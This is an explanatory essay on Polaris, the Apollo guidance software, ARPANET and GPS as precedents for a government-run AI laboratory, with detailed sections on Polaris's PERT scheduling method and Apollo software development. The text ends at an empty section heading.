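# Government-led technology successes (Polaris, Apollo guidance software, ARPANET and GPS) as precedents for a state-run AI laboratory

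## What these programs were and why they are cited

Polaris, the Apollo guidance software, ARPANET and the Global Positioning System (GPS) are four technologies that the United States government paid for and directed during the Cold War. Polaris was a nuclear missile launched from submarines. The Apollo software guided astronauts to the Moon and back, ARPANET was the computer network from which the Internet grew, and GPS is the satellite system that most modern navigation uses. People who argue that the American state can build advanced technology often cite the four together. The agencies in charge organised the work differently, but government employees did not do most of the building in any of the four.

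### The four programs

Polaris was the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972), the main political history of the program, reports that many people at first thought it impossible to build a missile with a range of over a thousand miles that a crew could fire from under water. The Navy set up a Special Projects Office for sea-based missiles in November 1955, under Rear Admiral William Raborn. *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department* (Watson) reports that the submarine USS George Washington launched two Polaris missiles on 20 July 1960. The submarine left on its first armed patrol that November, two days before the office's fifth anniversary, according to the Navy's own account, *SSP Celebrates the Command's 70th Birthday* (Jones, 2025). The speed of that work, and the fleet of 41 missile submarines that followed, gave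 Polaris its reputation.

The Apollo guidance software ran on small computers aboard the spacecraft. Each Moon mission carried two, one in the command module and one in the lunar module, with nearly identical hardware but different programs, according to American Scientist's *Moonshot Computing*. In August 1961, NASA contracted the Instrumentation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to design the whole guidance system. The contract, the first major one of the Apollo program, came 76 days after President Kennedy called for a Moon landing, according to *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Johnson and Giller, 1971), the software volume of the laboratory's final report. The first flight program flew on an uncrewed mission in August 1966, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The case for calling the software a success rests on the landings and the reliability of the computers.

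ARPANET connected computers at universities and research institutes by packet switching, which cuts a message into small blocks and sends each one separately. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), a research-funding arm of the Department of Defense, paid for it through a small office created in 1962, according to DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office*. The firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built the switching computers, and in October 1969 the first message passed between the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Stanford Research Institute. ARPANET is famous mostly because the Internet grew out of it.

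A GPS receiver measures its distance to four satellites at once to calculate its position in three dimensions and correct for the error in its own cheap clock. The Pentagon approved the program in December 1973. The first operational satellite went up in February 1978, and the military declared the system fully operational in April 1995. These dates come from *The Origins of GPS, and the Pioneers Who Launched the System*, by Parkinson, Powers and colleagues. Bradford Parkinson directed the program, and he and his co-authors wrote partly to rebut a rival claim to the invention from the Naval Research Laboratory, so their dates are safer to rely on than their division of the credit. The paper reports that more than a billion GPS receivers are in use.

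| Program | Start | First working result | Responsible agency | Main builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Office founded November 1955; missile approved December 1956 | Launches from a submarine, July 1960 | US Navy, Special Projects Office | Lockheed, Aerojet-General, Hercules |
| Apollo guidance | Contract of August 1961 | Uncrewed flight, August 1966; lunar landing, July 1969 | NASA | MIT Instrumentation Laboratory (design and software); AC Electronics, Kollsman, Raytheon (hardware) |
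| ARPANET | 1966 | First message between two sites, October 1969 | ARPA | Bolt Beranek and Newman; universities and research institutes |
| GPS | Approval of December 1973 | First satellite, February 1978; full operation, April 1995 | Joint program office under the Air Force | Rockwell (satellites); Aerospace Corporation (system studies and engineering) |

### The Cold War setting

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It launched a larger one within a month, and the American attempt to launch a satellite that December failed in public. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind in missiles. According to Watson, the government responded by creating ARPA and NASA, both founded in 1958, and speeding up the missile programs already under way. The Navy moved up its date for the first Polaris missiles by about two years.

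Polaris already had an office in 1955 and approval in 1956, but Sputnik gave it urgency and the highest national priority. A Soviet success also spurred Apollo. Kennedy appealed to Congress six weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight into orbit (MIT Technology Review, *Apollo's Rocket Scientists*, 2009). GPS was approved in a calmer period and, according to Parkinson and colleagues, had a much harder time in the Pentagon. Fear of a rival may therefore explain some of the success that people credit to good organisation.

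The four programs also shared people and laboratories. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance system for Polaris, and Johnson and Giller say that this record influenced NASA's choice of the laboratory for Apollo. In July 1961 NASA officials and laboratory staff went through the Polaris guidance schedule from conception to production and sketched a similar one for Apollo. The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, which planned the testing of Polaris, invented satellite navigation in 1958 after two of its scientists had tracked Sputnik by its radio signal. Its Transit satellites gave Polaris submarines their position, and GPS later adopted Transit's method of correcting for the signal delay caused by the upper atmosphere. Because the programs drew partly on the same network of engineers, they are not four fully independent proofs of what government can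 do.

### How the state builds technology

Such an effort centres on a program office, the government team that holds the budget, sets requirements and directs the contractors for one system. The classic example is Raborn's Special Projects Office, which recruited the best engineers from the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. A study group under it worked out the weapon's main specifications. The GPS office began with about 25 Air Force officers whom Parkinson had picked for their advanced degrees and their experience with hardware or testing. Engineers from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit company that works for the Air Force, supported them.

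An office of that size cannot build a missile or a satellite itself, so it hires a prime contractor, a firm that answers to the government for the whole system and hires subcontractors for its parts. Lockheed was the prime contractor for the Polaris missile. A company release in SpaceRef's *Fleet Ballistic Missile TRIDENT Open System Architecture Team earns DOD acquisition reform* dates the Navy's choice of Lockheed to 1955, but Watson writes that the Navy first asked Lockheed and Aerojet-General for ideas about a solid-fuel missile in January 1956. The discrepancy is a minor reason for caution about companies' accounts of their own contracts.

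Somebody must also act as systems integrator, making the separately built parts work together. A missile submarine needs a missile, a launcher, a navigation system and a fire-control system, and each can pass its own tests and still fail in combination with the others. The Navy office kept the technical direction of the whole weapon and left Lockheed to manage the missile. For the Apollo guidance system, NASA instead gave integration, assembly and testing to AC Electronics, a division of General Motors, which also built the inertial platform, the gyroscope assembly that keeps track of a spacecraft's orientation and acceleration. Kollsman made the optical instruments and Raytheon built the computer.

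A university laboratory designed that system under contract, an arrangement common in the Cold War and rarer in other fields. Hand (1971) writes in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*, the management volume of the final report, that the laboratory took on research at the frontier of its field and refused routine production except in small quantities. Once NASA had chosen the manufacturers, they sent engineers to live with the design teams at MIT, so that the people who would later build the equipment knew it from the drawing stage. Hand thought this partnership highly successful, though he was judging his own institution. Raytheon produced about 75 of the computers between 1963 and 1969, according to *Apollo Guidance Computer Activities*. NASA had awarded MIT the original contract without competition, a decision that was contentious, according to MIT Technology Review.

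Government laboratories had a part in this work. The Naval Research Laboratory built two test satellites for the GPS office. Work on the second-stage motor of the longer-range Polaris took place at the Allegany Ballistics Laboratory, which the Navy owned but the Hercules Powder Company ran and staffed. In all four programs the government paid for and directed the work, while firms and universities did most of the building. None of the programs closely resembles a laboratory in which civil servants themselves design and build the central product.

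The form of the contract matters as much as the choice of firm, because it determines who loses money when the work goes wrong. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the builder's allowable costs plus a fee, so it carries most of the risk of overruns. Suppose a firm estimates a job at $100 million and the fee is $8 million. If the costs rise to $150 million, the government pays $158 million. Under a milestone-based fixed-price agreement, the government pays set sums when the builder demonstrates agreed results, so the builder carries most of that risk. With a fixed total of $108 million, the firm would lose $42 million on the same overrun, and it would not be paid for any milestone it missed.

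Cost reimbursement suits work that nobody has done before, since no sensible company will commit to a fixed price for it, but it gives the builder little reason to economise. MIT had the purest form of this arrangement. Hand reports that the sponsoring agencies repaid the laboratory's costs, that MIT took no fee or profit, and that the Apollo contract was negotiated every year until 1966. The Navy still buys missiles on a cost-reimbursement basis. Lockheed Martin (2025) announced in February $383 million of further design work on the Trident missile, a successor to Polaris, partly for a fixed fee and partly for an incentive fee, which varies with how well the company meets agreed targets.

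### The usual explanation

Admirers of these programs tend to attribute their success to four conditions: a clear mission, a small elite team, a protected budget and partnership with contractors. This explanation is plausible and agrees with much in the participants' accounts, but it is still a hypothesis. If it is right, successful programs should have met all four conditions, and failed programs should have lacked at least one. Looking only at successes such as Polaris would introduce survivorship bias, because failed programs may have had the same features.

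Even the successes only partly fit the summary's picture of a clear mission, a small team and a protected budget. Polaris did not have a clear mission at first. The Special Projects Office spent its first year on a joint project with the Army to put Jupiter, a large liquid-fuelled missile, aboard ships. The mission became clear after participants in a study in the summer of 1956 learned that much lighter warheads were coming. Hand gives a peak of 700 people on Apollo at the MIT laboratory in mid-1965, including residents from industry. I-Connect007's *Behind the Scenes of the Apollo Mission at MIT*, a reprint of an MIT article, gives about 1,700, a figure from the laboratory's successor. The two counts may use different definitions, but both are too large for a small team. GPS hardly had a protected budget, since its founders say the Air Force tried several times to cancel it.

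### Why the question has returned

Interest in these programs has grown because some people now propose that the state should run the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which private companies currently build. The state could do so through nationalization, which means taking over a company or its main decisions, or by setting up its own laboratory. Supporters of either route cite Polaris, Apollo, ARPANET and GPS as proof that it could work. The four programs directly prove only that American governments of the 1950s to the 1970s had the state capacity (the ability to carry out what they decided to do) to build advanced technology. Separate evidence is needed to show whether today's government has that capacity, and whether building AI models is enough like building missiles or satellites for the comparison to hold.

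### Three meanings of success

People who call a program a success may mean that the technology worked, that the program stayed on schedule and within budget, or that the result was worth having. An admirer of GPS and a critic of government spending can therefore agree on the facts about a program and still disagree about whether it succeeded.

All four programs succeeded in the basic sense that the technology did what its sponsors wanted. The astronaut David Scott, who used the Apollo computer on two missions, told MIT's writers that none of the onboard computers ever failed. He was a satisfied user describing the machines in flight, so his account is not evidence of how smoothly the programming went.

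The record on cost and schedule is more mixed. Pryce's (2011) review of Sapolsky's book, in *The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List*, credits Polaris with delivering the required performance on time and on cost, in part because the Navy did not try for a fundamental advance in technology. But according to Watson's history, a panel of outside experts concluded in July 1957 that the planned missile, with a range of 1,500 nautical miles, needed a major improvement in rocketry. After Sputnik the Navy first sent an interim version to sea, ahead of schedule but with a range of only 1,200 nautical miles. The full-range model came later. Johnson and Giller list the difficulty of estimating time and manpower among the major recurrent problems of the Apollo software. GPS took more than 21 years from approval to full operation.

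The hardest thing to establish is whether a program was worth having. Polaris existed to deter a nuclear attack, and the absence of one does not show that Polaris prevented it. The value of a Moon landing depends on how much a country cares about prestige and exploration. The case is strongest for GPS and ARPANET, because so much of civilian life came to depend on them or on what grew out of them. Parkinson and colleagues insist that the GPS office planned for civilian users from the start, with a free signal open to anyone. But nobody approving the system in 1973 could have counted on a billion receivers, and most of the value people now see in ARPANET came from later networks that other people built.

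## Polaris: the missile program and the myth of its scheduling method

Polaris has the best record for speed of the four programs, and for decades many managers gave much of the credit to PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. PERT is a method of scheduling a project as a network of tasks with uncertain durations. When Sapolsky interviewed people who had worked on Polaris, each group told him that somebody else had used PERT.

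### From Jupiter to a solid-fuelled missile

Much of the Navy did not want ballistic missiles at first. In 1949 engineers set a German V-2 rocket on fire on a mock ship's deck to learn what a launch accident would do, and the damage exceeded their worst predictions. The Bureau of Aeronautics and the Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the Navy's missiles, considered such weapons too dangerous for ships. After the Eisenhower administration ordered an intermediate-range missile in 1955, the two bureaus competed for control of the Navy's version. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who became Chief of Naval Operations that August, instead gave it to a new Special Projects Office. He had Raborn report directly to him and carry a letter giving the missile priority over every other Navy program.

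*The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years* (Hernandez, 2026) reports that after a year of work on solid propellant, the office convinced the Navy to give up the joint Jupiter project with the Army. Jupiter needed liquid oxygen, which required complicated pumps and plumbing, took too long to load and boiled away inside a submarine. Raborn wanted a missile that was always ready to fire. But in Watson's account, nobody could yet make a large solid-fuel motor with enough power, or reliably shut one off at the exact speed needed to carry the warhead to its target.

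Lockheed and Aerojet-General's first design, Jupiter-S, was a cluster of solid rockets carrying Jupiter's heavy warhead, and it would have weighed 162,000 pounds. The lighter warheads announced at the 1956 summer study at Nobska Point, Massachusetts, made a much smaller missile possible. Polaris weighed 28,000 pounds, and one submarine could carry 16. The Special Projects Office quickly saw what the new warheads meant, but the advance came from nuclear weapon designers outside the office.

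### Organisation and competing designs

Each of the office's technical branches handled one part of the weapon. Captain Levering Smith, one of the Navy's leading experts on solid propellants, joined in May 1956 to head the propulsion branch, and by July 1957 he was technical director of the whole system. A coordinating body, the Steering Task Group, weighed the competing requirements of the different parts. By 1961 about 250 firms held contracts directly with the government and 9,000 more worked as subcontractors. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026), a student paper based partly on oral histories of the program, quotes this estimate from the management scholar Peter Morris.

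Raborn also invited criticism. He requested the report that an outside panel delivered in July 1957. The panel warned that the new propellant needed for the full-range missile might burn unstably and that the problem might not appear until late in testing. It therefore recommended a second, competing family of propellants as a backup, and the office paid for one.

The backup proved useful for the missile's second stage. Lockheed planned to steer both stages with jetevators, metal rings that swing into the exhaust. The hotter exhaust of the new propellants cracked the rings, and aluminium oxide particles jammed them. The Applied Physics Laboratory invented a rotating nozzle to replace them, and the Hercules Powder Company combined it with a fibreglass motor case and a more powerful propellant. The office supported this alternative from June 1958 and adopted it early in 1959. To avoid too many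 radical changes at once, the engineers kept the proven propellant and jetevators for the first stage and made its motor 30 inches longer.

### The schedule after Sputnik

The Navy had planned two versions before Sputnik. Polaris A was an interim missile, meant mainly for testing, which submarines would have to launch from the surface. Polaris B was the weapon the Navy really wanted. After Sputnik, the Navy decided to send the interim missile to sea first and added the ability to launch it underwater. Watson gives the following dates.

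| Version | Date planned before Sputnik | Date planned after Sputnik | Range (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris A, later A1 | January 1963 | June 1961 | 1,200 |
| Polaris B, later A2 | January 1965 | April 1962 | 1,500 |
| Polaris A3 | Not yet planned | Mid-1964 | 2,500 |

Accounts of Polaris often say that the Navy delivered it three years early. Papadopoulos (2021), a Navy historian, repeats the figure in *Selling a Strategy*, a study of how the service paid for the missile. By Watson's dates, the first patrol in November 1960 was a little over two years ahead of the original plan for the interim missile and about seven months ahead of the plan made after Sputnik. Both margins are impressive for a new weapon, but the Navy met the earlier date partly by changing what it would deliver. The full-range missile made its first successful test flight only that month.

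### Who paid for the priority

In January 1958 the Department of Defense gave Polaris a Brickbat 01 rating, which meant emergency priority for funds. Burke regarded Polaris as a national program and expected money from outside the Navy's budget. According to Papadopoulos, Burke had apparently received an assurance of this, but the money did not come. When the Special Projects Office had asked for $25 million for solid-propellant research in July 1956, the Pentagon had replied that the Navy must spend its money as Congress had authorised. The Pentagon's comptroller considered Polaris just another weapon and thought the Navy could pay for it by taking funds from its Regulus cruise missile.

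The Navy therefore had to fund the increases itself, an estimated $278 million in fiscal year 1958 and $650 million in 1959. The Brickbat rating let Raborn take money from the Navy's accounts for research, ordnance, shipbuilding and construction. From 1955 to 1967 the program cost about $11.2 billion, nearly 7% of all Navy appropriations. The burden was heavier than that share suggests, because Polaris absorbed 97% of the growth in the Navy's budget between fiscal years 1956 and 1961.

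To help pay for Polaris, the Navy cancelled Regulus, another missile called Triton and the Seamaster seaplane. The active fleet shrank from 967 ships in July 1957 to 812 in July 1960, although ageing ships and rising prices also contributed. Raborn's budget was well protected, but the rest of the Navy bore much of the cost, which a list of the Special Projects Office's achievements would leave out.

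### What the first version lacked

The A1's shorter range meant that a submarine had to come 300 nautical miles closer to its target than the Navy had wanted. The missile was also inaccurate. *NWAS Polaris Part 3*, an article on a naval history site, reports that designers expected a warhead to land within about two nautical miles of its target. This was accurate enough for Polaris's purpose, which was to strike cities, but the missile would have been of little use against a hardened military site.

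Other problems appeared once submarines were on patrol. Pentagon officials questioned whether a submarine's navigation was accurate enough to aim its missiles, so Smith asked the Applied Physics Laboratory to extend its testing to patrols. The laboratory had expected to stop testing after the first five boats. In 1963 its engineers investigated serious defects in the system that kept a submarine hovering at a steady depth. They built a copy of the controller, tested it in a simulator and found that the submarine's rolling disturbed the controller in an unexpected way.

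The most worrying trouble was in the W47 warhead. It weighed about 600 pounds, less than half as much as most warheads of the time, and had a yield of around 600 kilotons. To make it so light, its designers at the Livermore laboratory used a new way of compressing the nuclear core and worked out much of the design by computer simulation. Most of the later problems concerned reliability, including a fault in a safety device that engineers found after the warheads had entered service. A wire of neutron-absorbing metal sat inside the hollow core to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, and a motor had to pull it out as the warhead armed. The wire could turn brittle in storage and break, and a warhead with part of the wire still inside might have failed. The Navy had met its deadline with some weapons that might not have worked, and a schedule chart would not have shown the problem.

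### How PERT works

Before PERT, the Special Projects Office tracked progress by milestones, checking whether contractors had finished each piece of work by its planned date. Milestones showed what was late but did not reliably show how a delay in one part would affect the rest. The office developed PERT with Lockheed and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton in 1957 and 1958. Booz Allen says its analyst Bill Pocock sketched the idea on a hotel tablecloth while Navy staff described the program over dinner. The story may be true, but it is company publicity, and it wrongly says the Navy consulted Lockheed Martin, which was not formed until 1995.

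Planners using PERT first divide the project into activities and draw a network that shows which activities must finish before others can start. They then ask the engineers responsible for three estimates of each activity's duration: an optimistic one (*a*), the most likely one (*m*) and a pessimistic one (*b*). Two formulas turn the estimates into an expected duration and a standard deviation, which measures how far the real duration is likely to stray from the expected one:

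- Expected duration = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6
- Standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6

Suppose an engineer thinks that designing a motor will most likely take 6 weeks, but could take as few as 4 or as many as 14. The expected duration is (4 + 24 + 14) / 6 = 7 weeks, and the standard deviation is (14 − 4) / 6, or about 1.7 weeks. The expected duration is longer than the most likely one because the job could run late by more than it could finish early. The formula for the standard deviation is based on the rule of thumb that nearly all results in a bell-shaped distribution fall within three standard deviations of the average, so the range from *a* to *b* covers about six.

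The next step is to find the critical path, the longest chain of dependent activities from start to finish. The table gives an invented example with five activities.

| Activity | Must follow | *a*, *m*, *b* (weeks) | Expected duration (weeks) | Standard deviation (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design motor | Nothing | 4, 6, 14 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Build motor | Design motor | 6, 8, 16 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Build launcher | Nothing | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 0.7 |
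| Install launcher | Build launcher | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Test launch | Build motor; install launcher | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.3 |

The path through the motor takes 7 + 9 + 2 = 18 weeks, and the path through the launcher takes 10 + 3 + 2 = 15. The motor is therefore on the critical path, and any delay to it delays the whole project. The launcher has three weeks of slack. A manager with a few spare engineers should send them to the motor. This is not obvious from the table, because building the launcher is the longest single job.

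PERT also gives a probability of meeting a deadline. If the durations are independent, planners can find the standard deviation of the critical path's total duration by squaring the standard deviations along the path, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. For the motor path, the result is about 2.4 weeks. If the total follows a normal curve with an average of 18 weeks, the project has a 50% chance of finishing within 18 weeks and about an 80% chance within 20.

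This calculation is known to be flawed because it follows only one path. If trouble with the launcher raised its expected time before the test from 13 weeks to 16, the same as the motor's, each path would have about a 50% chance of being ready by week 16. The test can start on time only if both are ready. If the paths are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but a planner looking at either path alone would report 50%.

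With four such paths the chance falls to about 6%, and with ten to about one in a thousand. The error is smaller when a common cause delays several paths together, but the forecast is still too optimistic whenever several paths are close to critical. A program with thousands of firms working in parallel, as Polaris had, is especially prone to this error.

### What Sapolsky found

Laufer and Russell (2014), two writers on project management, reproduce the central passage of Sapolsky's evidence. Sapolsky asked executives at the contractors about the original PERT system, and none said they had used its data. Many thought the Navy's technical officers had, but the officers denied it and pointed to the program evaluators in the office's Plans and Programs division. The evaluators pointed to the Navy's representatives at the contractors' plants, who said it must have been someone else.

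Sapolsky concluded that PERT contributed little to the missile but helped greatly to protect the office's independence. Computers, coloured charts and energetic publicity persuaded outsiders that the Navy had an exceptional management system, so comptrollers and auditors interfered less. This protection depended on the right people believing that the system worked, whether or not it did. Technical managers resisted PERT at first, but their formal resistance faded when they realised that Raborn cared more about appearing to use the system than about using it.

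PERT was only part of a wider political effort. Pryce lists four strategies that Sapolsky identified among the program's supporters:

- Differentiation means setting a program apart from its competitors so clearly that they cannot challenge its claim on resources. Supporters of Polaris could argue that a submerged submarine was far harder to find and destroy than an aircraft carrier or a missile base on land.
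- Co-optation means bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or decisions so that they do not become a threat to it. The outside experts whom Raborn invited to review the missile had a technical purpose, but they also gave influential scientists a part in the program.
- Managerial innovation means introducing new techniques that suggest unusual competence, in order to win freedom from supervision. PERT was the main example.
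- Moderation means giving up short-term gains to build lasting support. The Navy's acceptance of a shorter-range missile as a first step shows similar restraint.

In Pryce's summary, Sapolsky attributed Polaris's success to the strategic need that people saw for the missile and to the office's real competence as a manager. He found that this competence did not lie in the system the office advertised.

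The interviews are good evidence on this point, since each group would have known what it had done itself. *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management* (Enright, Hamilton and Lehrer, 1990) provides some independent support. In it, Robert Hamilton, an engineer at the nonprofit MITRE Corporation who worked on Air Force systems, recalled visiting the Special Projects Office to see PERT. Somebody there told him that PERT was not much help to the managers, who already knew their plans and problems, but was exceptionally valuable for presenting the program to Congress. Hamilton was recalling the conversation about three decades later, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

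### The case for PERT

PERT's developers, Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, wrote in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959) that PERT would show managers how far the program had come, whether its schedules were valid and how a proposed change would affect them. They tested the technique on one component, designed a management system around it and programmed it for the NORC, an early Navy computer. They also discussed the difficulties of introducing PERT and the limitations of the model, so their claims were more careful than the publicity. An internal report of 1958 had already warned that the quality of the engineers' judgments would limit the results.

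Chao defends PERT more strongly. She argues that it gave the Navy and its contractors a common language, made reviews routine and sped up delivery, and she cites a reported saving of 20–25% in development time. That figure is weak evidence for PERT, because the Navy's emergency priority, its pressure on contractors after Sputnik and its choice of a less ambitious first missile also saved time, and there is no version of the program without PERT to compare. The Navy had also settled on solid fuel and a light warhead before PERT was in use. Chao herself reports that Gordon Pehrson, who headed the program's planning staff, called PERT cumbersome, and that contractors resented having to give pessimistic dates.

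A better defence is that PERT helped people to plan even if they ignored the computer's results. Charles Enright, who used it at the Martin company, valued it for making people think through how tasks depended on one another. Hamilton agreed that it was most useful for planning and less so for controlling work in progress. Archibald (1987), in *The history of modern project management*, recalled using what he knew of PERT to adopt a computerised network plan for the Polaris work he managed at Aerojet. His experience is evidence that network planning had some use on Polaris, but it is compatible with Sapolsky's finding, which concerned the data from the Navy's own system.

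Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, tried to explain why a planning technique might be useful even when its forecasts are not useful. He accepted Sapolsky's finding and complained that researchers on project management had mostly ignored it. He argued that planning techniques can give different groups a shared object to coordinate around, win trust and legitimacy for a project, and help people imagine an uncertain future as predictable. This makes sense of much of the conflicting testimony. A network chart could start a useful argument between two contractors and reassure a visiting congressman, even if no engineer looked at the printout.

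Engwall's account still does not establish how much PERT helped. Meetings and telephone calls might have coordinated the contractors just as well, and Enright and Hamilton both told stories of managers who preferred the telephone. The evidence supports a modest role for PERT in planning and a larger one in politics, but not the claim that it produced the missile.

The management writer Russell Stout, whom Laufer and Russell quote, pointed out that PERT became famous because people wrongly inferred from its presence in a successful program that it had helped to cause the success. The scholars Andrew Davies and Michael Hobday, whom Laufer and Russell also quote, instead credit inspired leadership, good management and a shared spirit of commitment. These causes are more plausible, but critics who infer them from Polaris's success rely on the same weak reasoning, because leaders of failed programs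 may have been inspiring too.

### How PERT spread

By mid-1958, Raborn's office had begun to publicise PERT as the first management tool of the nuclear and computer age. When the first Polaris missile flew from a submarine in 1960, the press gave PERT almost as much attention as the launch, according to Morris. By 1962 the US government had issued 139 documents and reports on the technique, and by 1964 the literature ran to nearly 1,000 books and articles. General Electric supplied PERT programs for its computers, public health officials considered using it for community services, and the organisers of the 1968 Winter Olympics in Grenoble used it to plan the Olympic village.

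In June 1962 the Department of Defense and NASA published a joint guide to PERT/Cost, an extension of PERT that attached a budget to the work in the network. Archibald had helped create a PERT program at Hughes Aircraft that influenced the guide. He recalled that the first reaction to PERT/Cost was negative and that most project professionals outside construction resisted network methods. One practical objection came from Hamilton, who thought PERT/Cost could be "murderous" when managers tried to control work already under way with it.

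The services were also competing with one another. According to Enright and colleagues, the Air Force developed its own variation because it was unwilling to be second to the Navy. The Department of Defense then arranged three trials of PERT/Cost, on the Air Force's TFX fighter, the Navy's Mark 48 torpedo and, as Hamilton remembered it, the Army's Lance missile. MITRE had the job of preparing the criteria for judging them. Before the evaluators had settled their method or gathered much experience, the department declared PERT/Cost a great success and required it on all acquisition programs above a certain size. Hamilton dated this requirement to between 1963 and 1965. Air Force program managers soon learned to apply for exemptions, arguing that they lacked the staff to run the system, and the department eventually made it optional, probably in the 1970s.

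## The Apollo guidance software

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory knew how to build gyroscopes and missile electronics, but it had never written software on the scale Apollo needed. Neither MIT nor NASA foresaw how much work the software would take, and by 1966 it threatened to delay the Moon landing.

### Why NASA chose MIT

The laboratory faced no competition for the contract, but by August 1961 it had studied related problems for nearly four years. Johnson and Giller report that in autumn 1957 a group at MIT began studying an uncrewed probe, under an Air Force contract, that would photograph another planet and return to Earth. NASA then paid the laboratory for two studies, one on guidance for uncrewed interplanetary missions and one on a preliminary design for a crewed lunar landing. The lunar study was still under way when Kennedy announced the goal of a lunar landing in May 1961. The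 Space Task Group, the NASA team in charge of human spaceflight, recommended a separate contract for guidance and chose MIT.

The laboratory had used subcontractors to build up a workforce quickly for Polaris, and its record there was good evidence that it could design guidance equipment. That record was weak evidence about programming, because the Apollo computer was the laboratory's first fully programmable digital computer, according to American Scientist. Nobody else bid, so there is no way to know whether a firm with more programming experience would have done better.

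The trade magazine *Electronics* (1967) traced the Apollo computer's design to a study of a Mars probe whose computer would have had its program wired permanently into memory. Nobody built the Mars computer, but its design became the basis for Apollo's, according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*.

Kennedy's goal was not specific enough for the programmers to begin in earnest. NASA did not decide until July 1962 whether the astronauts would land in the main spacecraft or leave it in lunar orbit and descend in a smaller one. Most of the hardware design did not depend on this decision, but the software did, and Johnson and Giller write that it lacked a definite goal until NASA chose the smaller lander. The programmers therefore did not have the clear mission that admirers see in Apollo until almost a year after the contract.

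### Programs made of wire

According to *Software woven into wire* (2019), the computer weighed 70 pounds and took up less than a cubic foot. It had 36,864 words of permanent memory and 2,048 words of erasable memory. Each word had 15 data bits and one error-detection bit, so the two memories together held about 76 kilobytes. An addition took 23.4 microseconds, so the computer could do roughly 43,000 a second.

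The permanent memory, called core rope, consisted of small magnetic rings and long wires. Workers at Raytheon threaded a wire through a ring to store a one and around it to store a zero. When the computer reversed a ring's magnetism, a pulse appeared only in the wires that ran through the ring. The pattern of pulses gave the stored instruction or number.

Core rope memory packed a lot of information into a small space and kept it when the power failed. But changing an instruction meant making new hardware, so the programmers had to finish well before a flight to leave time for manufacture and testing. After that, they could only work around an error by putting new values into the erasable memory. On Apollo 14 in 1971, a faulty switch sent signals that could have aborted the landing, and the astronauts bypassed the switch by typing 61 keystrokes.

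The programmers saved memory with the Interpreter, a program by Charles Muntz that let them write mathematics in a compact code. One instruction in this code could replace many machine instructions, but the computer had to translate it each time it ran, which was slow. Multiplying two vectors to obtain a third took about five milliseconds. The programmers therefore used the Interpreter for long calculations that could wait, and machine instructions for urgent work.

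The erasable memory was so small that different programs had to use the same locations at different times. If two programs used a location at the same time, one could overwrite the other's data. Johnson and Giller report that the laboratory normally made one engineer responsible for preventing such conflicts.

### From afterthought to bottleneck

In the early years the software was almost an afterthought. People at the laboratory assumed that Hal Laning, the mathematician who designed the computer's operating system, would handle it. Johnson and Giller describe a policy that engineers and scientists should program their own ideas instead of relying on separate programmers. Managers believed that a good engineer could learn programming more easily than a programmer could learn the engineering, and that a small group could follow each program from conception to flight.

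The policy broke down because too few people were good at both jobs and because the managers had greatly underestimated the testing. NASA also added work. In late 1964 MIT began designing a digital autopilot to replace an analog one Honeywell had been developing. The original computer did not have enough memory for it, so NASA had the computer enlarged and redesigned while the programmers were still learning to use the first version.

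Universe Today's *The Story of the Apollo Guidance Computer, Part 3* reports that the software staff eventually grew to 350 people. *Day Five*, a personal blog and a weaker source, puts the number above 350 for most of 1968. The table combines these figures with Johnson and Giller's account of the growth in programming and in the computers used for simulation.

| Year | Software work | Computers at the laboratory |
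|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Engineers write their own programs; the mission plan becomes definite in July | Honeywell 800 enters full use in May; needs 16 hours of operation a day instead of the predicted 4 |
| 1964 | Work on the digital autopilot begins | Honeywell 1800, about three times as powerful, enters full use in May |
| 1966 | Five flight programs in development at once; software overtakes hardware as the main task in November | Second Honeywell 1800 arrives |
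| 1967 | Six flight programs in development at once | IBM 360/75, about as powerful as four Honeywell 1800s, reaches full use in September |
| 1968 | Software staff of about 350 | Second IBM 360/75 replaces the remaining Honeywell 1800 |

The best evidence on cost is Rankin's 1972 thesis, *A Model of the Cost of Software Development*, which used the laboratory's accounts. Rankin found that the software had cost about $45 million by the first landing and $57 million by January 1971. Computers made up 45% of the cost up to the landing, and analysis, coding and testing about 15% each. The figures include simulators and the mathematical work behind the programs, and Rankin warned that the costs might seem excessive to readers who did not know this. Universe Today's estimate of 1,400 person-years before the landing fits these accounts, since it implies about $18,000 per person-year after computer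 costs.

The Shape of Code's *Apollo guidance computer software development process* (2025) reanalysed Rankin's data and found that all the releases together contained four times as many new instructions as the final one. It concluded that the programmers had worked by repeated revision. A commenter, David Morris, objected that the graph combined the programs for the two spacecraft into one series. Some of the apparent revision therefore came from writing a second program, but steady spending on every activity through most of the decade still suggests a good deal of reworking.

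Johnson and Giller give several reasons for the missed deadlines. Nobody could list all the tasks at the start of a new program or predict how often a test would send one back for redesign. Programmers with early deadlines tended to aim for the final one. Managers were slow to report delays because each first wanted to find out whether the problem was as bad as it sounded. PERT could not have solved these problems, since planners need to know the tasks before they can draw the network.

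### Tindall and the cuts

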